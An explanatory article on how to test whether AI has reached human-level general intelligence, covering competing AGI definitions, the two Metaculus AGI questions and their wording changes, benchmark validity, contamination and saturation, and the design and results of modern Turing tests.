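# Tests for judging whether AI has reached human-level general intelligence

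## What a test of general intelligence has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Narrow AI, such as a chess engine or a pocket calculator, does one kind of thing, sometimes far better than any person. Researchers have proposed many ways to tell whether a machine has reached AGI, including having it hold a conversation, sit exams, write programs, do paid work, learn an unfamiliar game or assemble a model car. None has won general acceptance. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

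Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on future arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The term came up again independently around 2002, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with the working title "Real AI". He thought that title was too controversial and asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel still calls the word "general" problematic because, he says, no real system will ever be totally general, though some are more general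 than others.

### Where the definitions part company

Definitions of general intelligence vary. OpenAI's 2018 Charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start.

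Hassabis's word "cognitive" excludes physical tasks such as walking, a restriction that *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises as not general at all. Gubrud's examples included running a mine and piloting an aeroplane. OpenAI's wording leaves open whether physical tasks count, because much economically valuable work is manual but the definition requires only "most" of it. A system without a body could therefore fully meet Hassabis's definition and fail any test that involves a robot.

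The word "human" also doesn't specify which people the machine should be compared with. The "Levels of AGI" scheme, which Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, has a bottom rung at the level of an unskilled human, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), while higher rungs compare the machine with skilled adults. A later DeepMind proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), uses a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Beating the median member of that sample is much easier than beating the best specialist in every field. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that people are not general either. They fail at large-scale arithmetic and do well mostly on the tasks their surroundings have prepared them for, so "human-level" is only a "sociological comparison". That seems right as a theoretical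 point, but a judge can still use such a comparison if the comparison group is specified.

The last disagreement is over whether a system must already perform well or must be able to learn. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) identifies a weakness in each definition. A system with enough narrow skills can come close to meeting a performance definition without having what anyone meant by general intelligence. A learning definition must specify what counts as learning, including whether a model has learned anything when it picks up a trick from examples in its instructions. Researchers disagree on this question even when they are judging the same language models. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that AGI came with the first large language models, because people could give them an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, another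 veteran of the field, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first.

These differences change verdicts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against several families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held only where task performance was the measure. It failed under a scheme of capability levels, a battery modelled on human psychological testing and Chollet's learning measure, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without data on machines replacing workers. One author did all the scoring and the systems have since improved, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight. The variation between them is the useful result, because they were all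 based on the same evidence.

### Why forecasts and contracts need a checkable condition

If one forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2050, they may disagree about what machines will be able to do or only about what "AGI" means, and no event could show which of them was right. In surveys cited by Aguilera Briones, experts gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but they gave the full automation of labour a 50% chance only by 2116. The surveys predate today's systems, so their dates are stale, but a 69-year gap between two conditions that sound nearly alike is hard to attribute to technology.

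A vague concept such as general intelligence can be tested through an operationalisation, a concrete, checkable condition that stands in for it. On a forecasting site such as Metaculus, which hosts two much-cited AGI questions, the operationalisation is a question's resolution criteria, the written conditions under which the site declares the question answered.

Contracts that depend on AGI also need a definition precise enough to settle disputes, and OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft shows how hard it is to write one. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows a provision under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once AGI existed. The definition in OpenAI's Charter was far too loose to settle a dispute over that. According to press reports from December 2024, the companies had agreed on a financial test,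 under which AGI would count as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant could check this, but it measures the ability to make a profit rather than general intelligence. A popular product with one narrow use might pass, while a highly capable system might fail because it cost too much to run.

In October 2025 the parties changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, according to OpenAI's announcement. This settled who would decide, but not what they should look for. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so the payments no longer depend on anyone deciding what AGI is. Willison reads the phrase as the end of the clause.

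### What passing or failing can prove

A checkable condition can be necessary for AGI, sufficient for it, or only an indicator of it. A condition is necessary if nothing qualifies without meeting it. Passing an eyesight check is necessary for a driving licence, but someone who passes may still drive dangerously. A condition is sufficient if anything that meets it qualifies. Swimming the English Channel is sufficient to show that someone can swim, but most swimmers will never try it, so not having done it doesn't show that someone can't swim. An indicator only changes how likely it is that a system qualifies. A wet pavement, for example, suggests rain, but street cleaning could also explain it.

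Many arguments about AGI treat a mere indicator as a necessary or sufficient condition. A sceptic who rules out AGI because no robot can yet do some household chore assumes that the chore is necessary, while an enthusiast who announces AGI because of an exam score assumes that the exam is sufficient. Both assumptions need defending, but people usually don't defend them. Burnell and colleagues are more careful. They divide human cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and attention, and argue that a system with a serious weakness in any of them will probably fail at some everyday tasks that most people manage. That makes each faculty close to a necessary condition. They do not claim that the ten together are sufficient, and they think even a system in the 99th percentile of their human sample on all ten would need further scrutiny.

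Chess is the standard example of a test that a machine can pass without general intelligence. For much of the twentieth century, playing chess well seemed to be a sign of intelligence. Games also suited early researchers because, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, fixed rules limit the scope of the problem. In 1997, IBM's machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions with criteria that its builders had tuned for chess. It could not have played another board game, such as draughts. The "Levels of AGI" table, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), lists Deep Blue as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", which means that it performs at least as well as 99% of skilled adults on a narrow task.

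The mistake was to assume that chess skill indicates the same things in a machine as in a person. A person learns chess with the same mind that learned to talk, plan a journey and follow an argument, so among people chess skill is a fair indicator of other abilities. Deep Blue was built for chess alone and had no such general ability, so its skill at chess was not evidence that it could do anything else.

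Musser describes how the field redrew the boundary between human and machine after computers mastered chess, and again after they mastered Go. Critics call this moving the goalposts, but researchers may have simply learned that playing chess well was never sufficient for general intelligence. In the case of Deep Blue, that is surely the better explanation. But an outsider can tell a correction from an evasion only if someone wrote the condition down beforehand and gave public reasons for changing it.

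### How a test stops being informative

Chess turned out to lack what psychologists call construct validity, which is how far a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of 445 AI benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Of the papers that defined the ability being tested, nearly half used a contested definition. A benchmark can also lack validity for mundane reasons. Examiners who write a mathematics exam for pupils without calculators pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model will handle awkward numbers.

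A valid test can also become unreliable through contamination, which is the presence of its questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the web, where many tests are published, and a model that has seen the questions may be recalling answers when it appears to reason. One check is to write new questions of the same kind. When researchers did this for GSM8K, a well-known set of school arithmetic problems, scores dropped significantly, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination.

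A benchmark score can become a worse proxy for general ability even if the questions stay secret and nobody cheats. At first the score rises when a model gets better in general, because nobody has built a model with that benchmark in mind. Once the benchmark is well known, developers try many training methods and keep those that raise the score. Some of these methods improve the underlying ability, while others help only with the benchmark's format and style of question. After enough rounds of selection, the score has risen more than the ability has. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

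A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures part of this with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the error expected for a test of that size. The index approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. On a test of 1,000 questions, best and fifth-best scores of 95% and 93% give an index of about 0.89, while scores of 95% and 80% give about 0.03. By this measure, 29 of 60 language benchmarks showed saturation. That count depends on a judgement about how much a test's length should matter. Under other settings, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, although their ranking barely changed. The index also does not distinguish a solved test from one on which every leading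 model is stuck at the same low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation.

Older benchmarks were more often saturated. Keeping test questions private seemed to give little protection against saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did this, which is weak evidence for dropping the precaution. Saturation also doesn't establish whether models are intelligent. Models can pass the human score on a benchmark while their scores still differ clearly from one another, and they can saturate a benchmark that measures nothing of interest.

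### Five things to fix before testing

Anyone judging a claim of AGI should be able to say, before seeing a result, what each of these is.

1. The system. Modern products combine a model with instructions, tools and a harness, the software that connects the model to its task. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole assembly, and they concede the drawback: it is a little like concluding that people become more intelligent when handed a calculator. Results from one system do not count for another. The proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 came from an internal model more capable than Astra, so it is not evidence about what Astra can do alone.

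2. The task. Performance is only as general as the set of tasks behind it, and a claimant who picks the set afterwards can pick one the system happens to do well on. The judge needs the exact tasks, or a rule for drawing them, and some assurance that the system has not practised on them.

3. The conditions. These include time, tools, human help and the number of attempts, and any human comparison group should work under the same ones. Small differences in set-up can matter enormously. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests, as AGI Society reports.

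4. The threshold. "Better than humans" needs a group of humans, a point in their range and a rule for combining scores. Nine perfect results and one zero average out at 90%, which looks splendid unless the zero is for memory. The rule should also say whether one success is enough, because the same model can do very differently on repeated runs.

5. Who decides. Someone writes the criterion, someone certifies that a system has met it, and someone may later revise it. Aguilera Briones observes that a criterion is not false because its author profits from the verdict, but its independence suffers, much as it would if a firm wrote its own safety standard. An outside body should check both the tasks and the results.

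Huang and Brockman, in September 2026, had more or less settled the first of these and left the other four open.

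## Reading the two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events for points and reputation, without staking money. On a question about a date, each forecaster spreads probability over the possible dates, and the site combines the answers into one community forecast. The community median is the date with half of that combined probability before it and half after. Metaculus also runs tournaments with cash prizes, and some of them compare AI programs' forecasts with the human community's. Question writers must word each question so that a stranger can settle it years later. This is hard, and even professionally edited questions often end in a dispute or an annulment.

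When people cite Metaculus on AGI, they usually mean one of two questions from 2020. The weak question, number 3479, concerns the first "weakly general AI system". The strong question, number 5121, concerns the first "general AI system" and includes assembling the model Ferrari. Each requires a single system to complete four tasks. Forecasters are predicting when a system will meet those conditions, though the title may suggest something else.

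### The weak question

Anthony, a Metaculus user who gives no surname, opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* on 18 January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) is a full copy that has the question's original date but the wording of March 2023. The question's introduction begins by noting that experts disagree. In one survey, half of AI researchers gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, while a fifth put the even chance at 2100 or later. Anthony wanted to "tighten these probability intervals considerably" and offered the four criteria as a definition "for these purposes".

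By Anthony's account, a typical college-educated person could easily do all four. The system must:

1. Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges talk to a machine and try to tell it from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award. The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest, and the silver award was for text conversation.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande data set. These problems turn on what a word refers to. In "the cup didn't fit in the box because it was too big", common sense tells a person that "it" is the cup.
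3. Match the 75th percentile of human candidates on the mathematics section of an SAT paper from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages. The SAT is an American university entrance exam, and in 2016 this meant a score of 600 out of 800.
4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

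"Easily" is a stretch for the third item, since about three-quarters of each year's candidates fall below the mark by definition. The fourth item, the game condition, is the only part of either question that measures learning, because it limits how much practice a system may need. A system can meet the first three with abilities it already has.

### The strong question

Matthew Barnett (2020) opened *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* seven months later, on 23 August. The list below follows the wording of March 2026, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves. An older copy, on the play-money betting site Manifold, differs in the third item. The system must:

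1. Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio files. "Adversarial" means that the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the humans, and to expose the machine.
2. Assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, as sold in about 2021, or an equivalent. It must work autonomously from instructions written for people, once someone has equipped it with suitable actuators, such as robot arms.
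3. Average at least 90% across all subjects in the question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, a large multiple-choice exam known as MMLU.
4. Reach at least 90% top-1 strict accuracy on the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark from Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues. This is the share of problems for which the system's single submitted program passes every test case. Writing ten programs and keeping the best one does not count.

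Barnett's comparison group is "at least some humans", which is far more demanding than Anthony's typical graduate. Some human must be able to do each task, but no one person has to be able to do them all. A patient hobbyist could build the car but fail the questions on law, and a good programmer might be unable to do either.

The strong question is lenient in other ways. One success is enough for the Turing test and the car-assembly task, even though the first criterion includes the word "reliably". A "sufficiently similar" demonstration also counts, and Metaculus staff decide whether a Turing test was well designed. The exam and coding thresholds have no such leeway, so a score of 89.9% does not meet a 90% threshold.

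Despite the questions' names, a system could satisfy the strong one without satisfying the weak one. The strong question includes no video game and no limit on practice, so a system could build the car, pass the exams and still need a thousand hours to get through Montezuma's Revenge. A forecaster posting as jacobpfau, in a discussion under Linch's *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020*, thought that the weak question "would be far from AGI" without the game. The weak question will probably still resolve first, though the wording of the two questions does not guarantee it.

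### What counts as one system

Both questions contain nearly the same unified-system clause. The system must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game or builds the car. According to both questions, this requirement is meant to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above", not to add a test of introspection.

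Without the clause requiring a single unified system, the tests would lose most of their value as evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) argued that the weak question's tasks are easier than matching a person at everything, but that a system would need some impressive general intelligence to succeed in such different domains. That inference fails if the system is four separate programs packaged together, each as narrow as Deep Blue.

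The clause also rules out combining results from different systems. In February 2025, Ånestrand's *Forecasting AGI* reviewed progress on the strong question using GPT-4o's 88.7% on the exam, GPT-4's 22% on the coding problems, and a guess that a third model, o3, would exceed 50% on the coding problems. That was a reasonable way to describe the field when few developers had tested their best models on either benchmark. But even if every figure had been above 90%, together they would not have satisfied the question, because they came from different systems.

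How to treat systems with several parts is less clear. "Sub-system" can't cover every division of labour inside a machine, since all software has components with different jobs, as does a brain. The clause's examples are also weaker evidence of integration than they used to be. In 2020, a program that could discuss its own play in a video game would have been strong evidence. Now a developer can put a language model in front of almost any collection of tools and have it produce fluent commentary from their logs. A judge should therefore follow the question's stated aim and check whether any part exists mainly to do the tested tasks and whether the whole system can handle others.

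A language model might plan the assembly of the car and call a separate robot policy, a neural network that turns camera images into arm movements. If the developer trained the policy on this kit or very similar ones, the system has the kind of specialised part that the clause excludes. If the policy can do many sorts of manual work from written instructions, and the language model also receives the camera images, there is a good case for calling the combination one system. Barnett's phrase about equipping it with actuators already allows for a body supplied separately. The judge can learn more by hiding a wheel halfway through and asking the system what has gone wrong. A language model with no real connection to the work may go on describing a step from the manual that the arm cannot complete.

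A model facing Montezuma's Revenge might instead write and run a program that learns the game by trial and error. The program is narrow, but no human supplied it, and a person who writes software to do a tedious job has still done the job. The model and program should probably count as one system if the model builds the program during the test, gives it only the screen and the standard controls, and can report on how the game is going. Downloading a finished solver would not count as learning the game. Play by every copy of the program should also count towards the limit, so a hundred copies playing for an hour each would reach it. One can object that the program has learned the game while the model knows no more about it than before, and the wording does not settle that objection.

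Companies also sell teams of agents as one product. A product that sends exam questions to a mathematics model and games to a game-playing model is still a bundle, even if it has one name, one price and one chat window. Copies of one general model working under different instructions seem acceptable, because none of them is specialised for a test task. A team of different general models is harder to judge if each can attempt all four tasks but is much better at one of them. A strict reader could fairly call that team cobbled together, while a lenient one could point out that every member is general. At a minimum, the same team in the same configuration should attempt all four tasks.

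### Three routes to resolution

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, the older copy of the strong question, can resolve in three ways, "whichever comes first".

One way to resolve the question is a direct demonstration that a single system meets all four criteria. The wording doesn't require the demonstrations to take place on the same day.

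Another is a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system is able to satisfy the criteria. The developers need only state that the system can do these things, so a literal reader could resolve the question before any robot had attempted the Ferrari task, although the word "tested" in the title suggests that a test is required. Barnett also does not specify who judges whether a statement is credible.

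The announcements of September 2026 do not qualify even by this route. Jensen Huang was not speaking as the developer of GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman was, but he did not say that Astra could build a model car or reach 90% on a coding benchmark. Metaculus still listed the strong question as open in late 2026.

The last route is a majority vote of a special committee, made up of the question's author and two AI experts whom he chooses "in good faith". This gives the author a great deal of influence over the result, though the two experts can outvote him.

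Anthony's question has the same committee, but its members vote only "in case of contention", when people disagree about whether a system qualifies. In Barnett's question the committee is a separate way to resolve the question, so it could in principle find that a system qualifies even if its developers have demonstrated nothing and made no statement. But if a company declares that its system meets Barnett's criteria and outsiders don't believe it, no rule sends that dispute to the committee. Someone at Metaculus would presumably have to decide whether the statement was credible, or wait for the committee to act.

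Both questions resolve to the date when someone first publicly described the qualifying system and its capabilities, in a talk, press release, paper or other report. The decision that the system qualifies can come much later. If a laboratory described a system in March and a committee accepted it in September, the question would resolve to March. An open question is therefore weak evidence that no existing system qualifies, because a qualifying system may exist but not yet have been accepted.

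### How the wording has changed

The weak question was originally about AGI, without the qualifier "weak". When Matthew van der Merwe quoted its criteria in a comment under Linch's post on 8 October 2020, they defined "an artificial general intelligence", and Astral Codex Ten still described it as a question about the "first AGI" in February 2021. By March 2023 the title referred to a "weakly general" system, but the four criteria were identical to those of October 2020. The web address of the Metaculus page still contains the old title. The question was probably renamed because the site by then had two questions about the first general AI, one much harder than the other. Van der Merwe had also warned that the criteria were quite different from what people normally mean by AGI. An article from 2020 or 2021 that gives a Metaculus date for "AGI" may well be using the weak question.

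That question has also limited the system's training data to fewer than ten SAT papers, although other mathematics problems were allowed if they were arguably distinct from SAT questions. The limit was in the October 2020 wording and was still there in March 2023. Anyone judging a claim against a later version should check for the limit, because it alone could decide the result.

The limit was a sensible guard against contamination, but it is hard to check because SAT questions are common on the web and developers rarely publish a list of their training data. Bettors on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* pointed out that no company would remove useful mathematics questions just to satisfy a forecasting site. The market's creator said that expert consensus would settle it, regardless of the strict Metaculus wording. Under that wording, a system could get full marks on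 every SAT paper and still fail because its training data exceeded the limit.

The strong question's third criterion once required at least 75% in every subject of the Hendrycks set as well as the 90% average. Manifold's copy includes this 75% minimum, and Ånestrand quoted it on 4 February 2025, but it is missing from the copy that Longterm Wiki took on 15 March 2026. It is unclear who removed it or why. One practical reason could be that a subject with enough errors in its answer key would keep even a perfect candidate below 75%.

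The change lets a system meet the requirement despite a serious weakness in one subject. The set has 57 subjects, so a system that scores 91% in 56 of them and 34% in the last averages exactly 90%, which is enough under the new wording but not the old. On four-option questions, 34% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The minimum score for each subject was the strong question's only protection against a serious weakness hidden in an average, and that protection was worth having in a test of general ability. Removing it also made the Manifold market inconsistent, because its stated rule is to follow the same criteria as Metaculus, but it displays criteria that Metaculus no longer uses.

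Barnett had moved on from the question long before this. When the essay *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions* borrowed his criteria almost word for word, he replied that "this operationalization is out of date" and that he now had a question with "a more thorough, and clearer definition of AGI". The replacement, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), has no robot, exam or coding problem. It keeps the two-hour conversation but makes it much stricter by requiring all judges and human participants to be experts on how AI systems fail. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants.

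Barnett's reply shows that he no longer considered the model car necessary to a definition of AGI, but it does not explain why he dropped the other three tasks. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on the year a machine will pass a high-quality Turing test, refers bettors to one of his Metaculus questions for testing criteria. On Metaculus itself, most forecasters stayed with the older version. An undated copy of the replacement's page shows 171 forecasters, while the strong question had about 1,900 in late 2026.

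## Running a Turing test whose result can be trusted

Barnett's replacement question and both older Metaculus questions include a Turing test, but recent results from such tests look contradictory. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reported that judges picked one language model over a real person as the human in 73% of games. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reported that judges correctly identified another model as the machine in 36 of 37 games. The two studies tested different models, but they also used different prompts, time limits and surroundings.

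### Turing's game and Turing's forecast

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman, both out of sight, answer a judge's typed questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, while the woman tries to help the judge tell them apart. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as in the original game.

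Turing's criterion is this comparison, and it sets no percentage or time limit. Applying it requires running the game both with the machine and with the man. On the reading that Temtsin and colleagues follow, the machine passes if judges do no better against it than against the man.

Turing also predicted in the paper that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making a correct identification after five minutes of questioning. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not part of the criterion. The organisers of a 2014 contest nevertheless treated fooling 30% of judges as a pass mark, although at that rate most judges still identify the human correctly. They announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Its developers had given it the character of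 a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made judges more forgiving of its limited conversation.

Temtsin and colleagues ran both the man-and-woman game and the human-and-machine game at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with 37 games of each kind and no time limit. Judges told the man from the woman in 16 games, about what chance would give. They told GPT-4-Turbo from a human in 36, so the model clearly failed Turing's criterion. That model is now several generations old, and the researchers prompted it to use formal language and write at most two sentences, so the result is poor evidence about a stronger model with a better prompt. The man-and-woman games still suggest that the 50% mark in most modern tests is close to Turing's own standard, although with 37 games the judges' true success rate could be anywhere from 28% to 59%.

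### Choices that make the test easier or harder

In a two-party Turing test, the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a human and a machine at once and decides which is the human. The three-party test is usually harder for the machine because the judge can put the same question to both and compare the answers. The judge also knows that exactly one of them is a machine, whereas trusting judges in a two-party test may call nearly everyone human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) gave judges five minutes with a single partner. The judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people for human 67% of the time. GPT-4 passed a 50% threshold but scored 13 points below the people, so a two-party score means little without the human score for comparison.

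More time helps a judge who has good questions left to ask. Temtsin and colleagues' judges took about 14 minutes on average when one contestant was a machine and 24 minutes when both were people. The researchers recommend allowing 44 minutes, but warn that a machine can use up a fixed time limit with long answers, which organisers can prevent by capping message length. In their data, though, longer tests did not produce more accurate verdicts.

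Turing said in a 1952 radio broadcast that the judge should not be an expert on machines. Lay judges are the right choice for testing whether a machine can fool ordinary people, but experts are better for testing a claim of human-level ability, because they know where language models tend to fail and can keep pressing on a weakness. Instructions matter too, because judges who aren't told to expose the machine may simply chat.

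The human witness, the person who competes with the machine, can lose through boredom. One remedy is to pay witnesses for succeeding. Wellyanto and colleagues ran a variant in which an impostor imitates a particular person whom the judge knows. They paid the judge and the real person $5 each for a correct verdict, and the impostor $10 for a wrong one. Some designs instead give witnesses a reason to seem like machines. In the online game "Human or Not?", which had about 1.5 million players, people could pretend to be chatbots to mislead their partners. If a judge mistakes such a person for a machine, the verdict is not evidence of the machine's skill.

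A persona prompt tells a model what kind of person to imitate. It can stop the model from sounding like a polite assistant, and a modest character gives it an excuse for not knowing things. Jones and Bergen's prompt, which *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) reproduces, describes a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, and includes the line "You do not have expansive world knowledge, and don't pretend to." Every model needs some instructions, if only to stop it from admitting that it is an AI, but whoever wrote the prompt deserves part of the credit for a pass. Bergen similarly said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out for themselves what that takes.

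In a typed test, judges can't hear the machine, and organisers can delay its replies to disguise its speed. Live speech is harder for the machine, which has to get intonation and timing right as well as the words. The strong question is between the two in difficulty because it allows audio files. A machine might need to produce a convincing voice message, but it could prepare the message before sending it.

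The number of games and the pass mark have to suit each other. With few games, luck can put a poor machine over the mark or keep a good one below it. Many researchers set no minimum score and count a machine as passing if judges do not identify it significantly more often than chance. Under that rule, a small test is easier to pass than a large one, because judges in a small test must beat chance by a wide margin for the difference to be significant.

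### Four sets of rules

The weak question takes its Turing test from the Loebner Prize. Question 11861 is Barnett's replacement for the strong question. In the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, on the website Long Bets, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that a machine will pass a Turing test by the end of 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor predicts that none will.

| | Loebner silver award | Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Question 11861 | Strong question |
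|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 25 minutes for each pair | Two hours for each interview | At least two hours | Two hours |
| Judges | Four | Three | Experts on how AI fails | Told to expose the machine |
| Human witnesses | Four | Three, unknown to the judges | Experts on how AI fails | Not specified |
| Medium | Text | Text | Any that allows language | Text, images and audio files |
| Pass mark | Fool half the judges | Fool two judges, and match or outrank two of the three humans | Half the judges rate the machine above a fifth of the humans | "Reliably", but one demonstration is enough |

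The Loebner figures come from the 2018 final, as described in *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a blog post from May 2023. The organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then ended the contest, and no chatbot ever won silver. Metaculus administrators noted that Loebner judges used to ask Winograd questions, the pronoun puzzles that also appear in the weak question. The administrators therefore read the criterion as an adversarial test by reasonably well-informed judges, so an experiment whose judges have no special knowledge of AI probably doesn't count.

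Whether a machine fools half of four judges depends heavily on chance. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would fool each judge with probability 1/2, and at least two of the four with probability 11/16, or 69%. A much worse machine that fools each judge only a quarter of the time would still win silver in 26% of contests. A single contest could not establish that a machine succeeds "reliably", as Anthony's criterion requires.

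Kurzweil and Kapor have $20,000 at stake in a bet on the Turing test, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the procedure. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. Each judge then decides which candidates are human and ranks all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must fool at least two judges, and its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the people. All the candidates may invent a life story. The rules define a human as someone whose intelligence isn't enhanced by a machine, even one outside the body, so judges presumably can't use software to detect AI writing.

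These rules require many hours of testing but produce few rankings. Suppose the computer is indistinguishable from the people, so each judge ranks the four at random and calls the lowest one the machine. The computer passes whenever its median rank is 3 or 4, which happens half the time, and in a few of the cases where its median is 2. Its chance of passing a trial is therefore 9/16, or 56%, so it would fail almost as often as it passed. Kurzweil requires at least three trials in a session but doesn't specify how many the computer has to pass. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) put the bet to Metaculus forecasters, who in October 2025 gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance.

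Question 11861 has the toughest judges but a surprisingly low pass mark. With five human witnesses, the machine passes if half the judges rate it more human than at least one witness. It can therefore pass even if the other half correctly name it as the impostor, although judges picking at random among the six candidates would name it only 17% of the time. With one human witness, the pass mark is an ordinary 50%, so organisers can make the test easier by adding witnesses. The strong question has no numerical pass mark, so Metaculus staff would presumably have to supply one.

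### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

Jones and Bergen first reported the five-minute games in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and added a longer version in a paper of May 2026. For the five-minute games, they recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each of the 284 participants played four rounds as judge and four as witness. The judge saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and no message could exceed 300 characters. A typical chat had only eight messages, about four of them from the judge.

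The machines included GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with and without the persona prompt. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt and these models after trying five prompts and seven models. They added GPT-4o without a persona, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot a weak opponent. In the table below, the win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. The last column, calculated from the counts, gives a 95% interval, roughly the range of long-run win rates that fit the result.

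| Machine | Time limit | Wins / games | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 5 min | 185 / 254 | 72.8% | 67–78% |
| LLaMa, persona | 5 min | 139 / 247 | 56.3% | 50–62% |
| LLaMa, no persona | 5 min | 47 / 123 | 38.2% | 30–47% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 5 min | 50 / 141 | 35.5% | 28–44% |
| ELIZA | 5 min | 31 / 133 | 23.3% | 17–31% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 5 min | 27 / 125 | 21.6% | 15–30% |
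| GPT-5, persona | 15 min | 89 / 150 | 59.3% | 51–67% |
| LLaMa, persona | 15 min | 84 / 151 | 55.6% | 48–63% |
| ELIZA | 15 min | 16 / 95 | 16.8% | 11–26% |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without a persona, modern models did little better than ELIZA, and GPT-4o did slightly worse. ELIZA won some games because its replies were odd, and a few judges thought no AI would be so rude.

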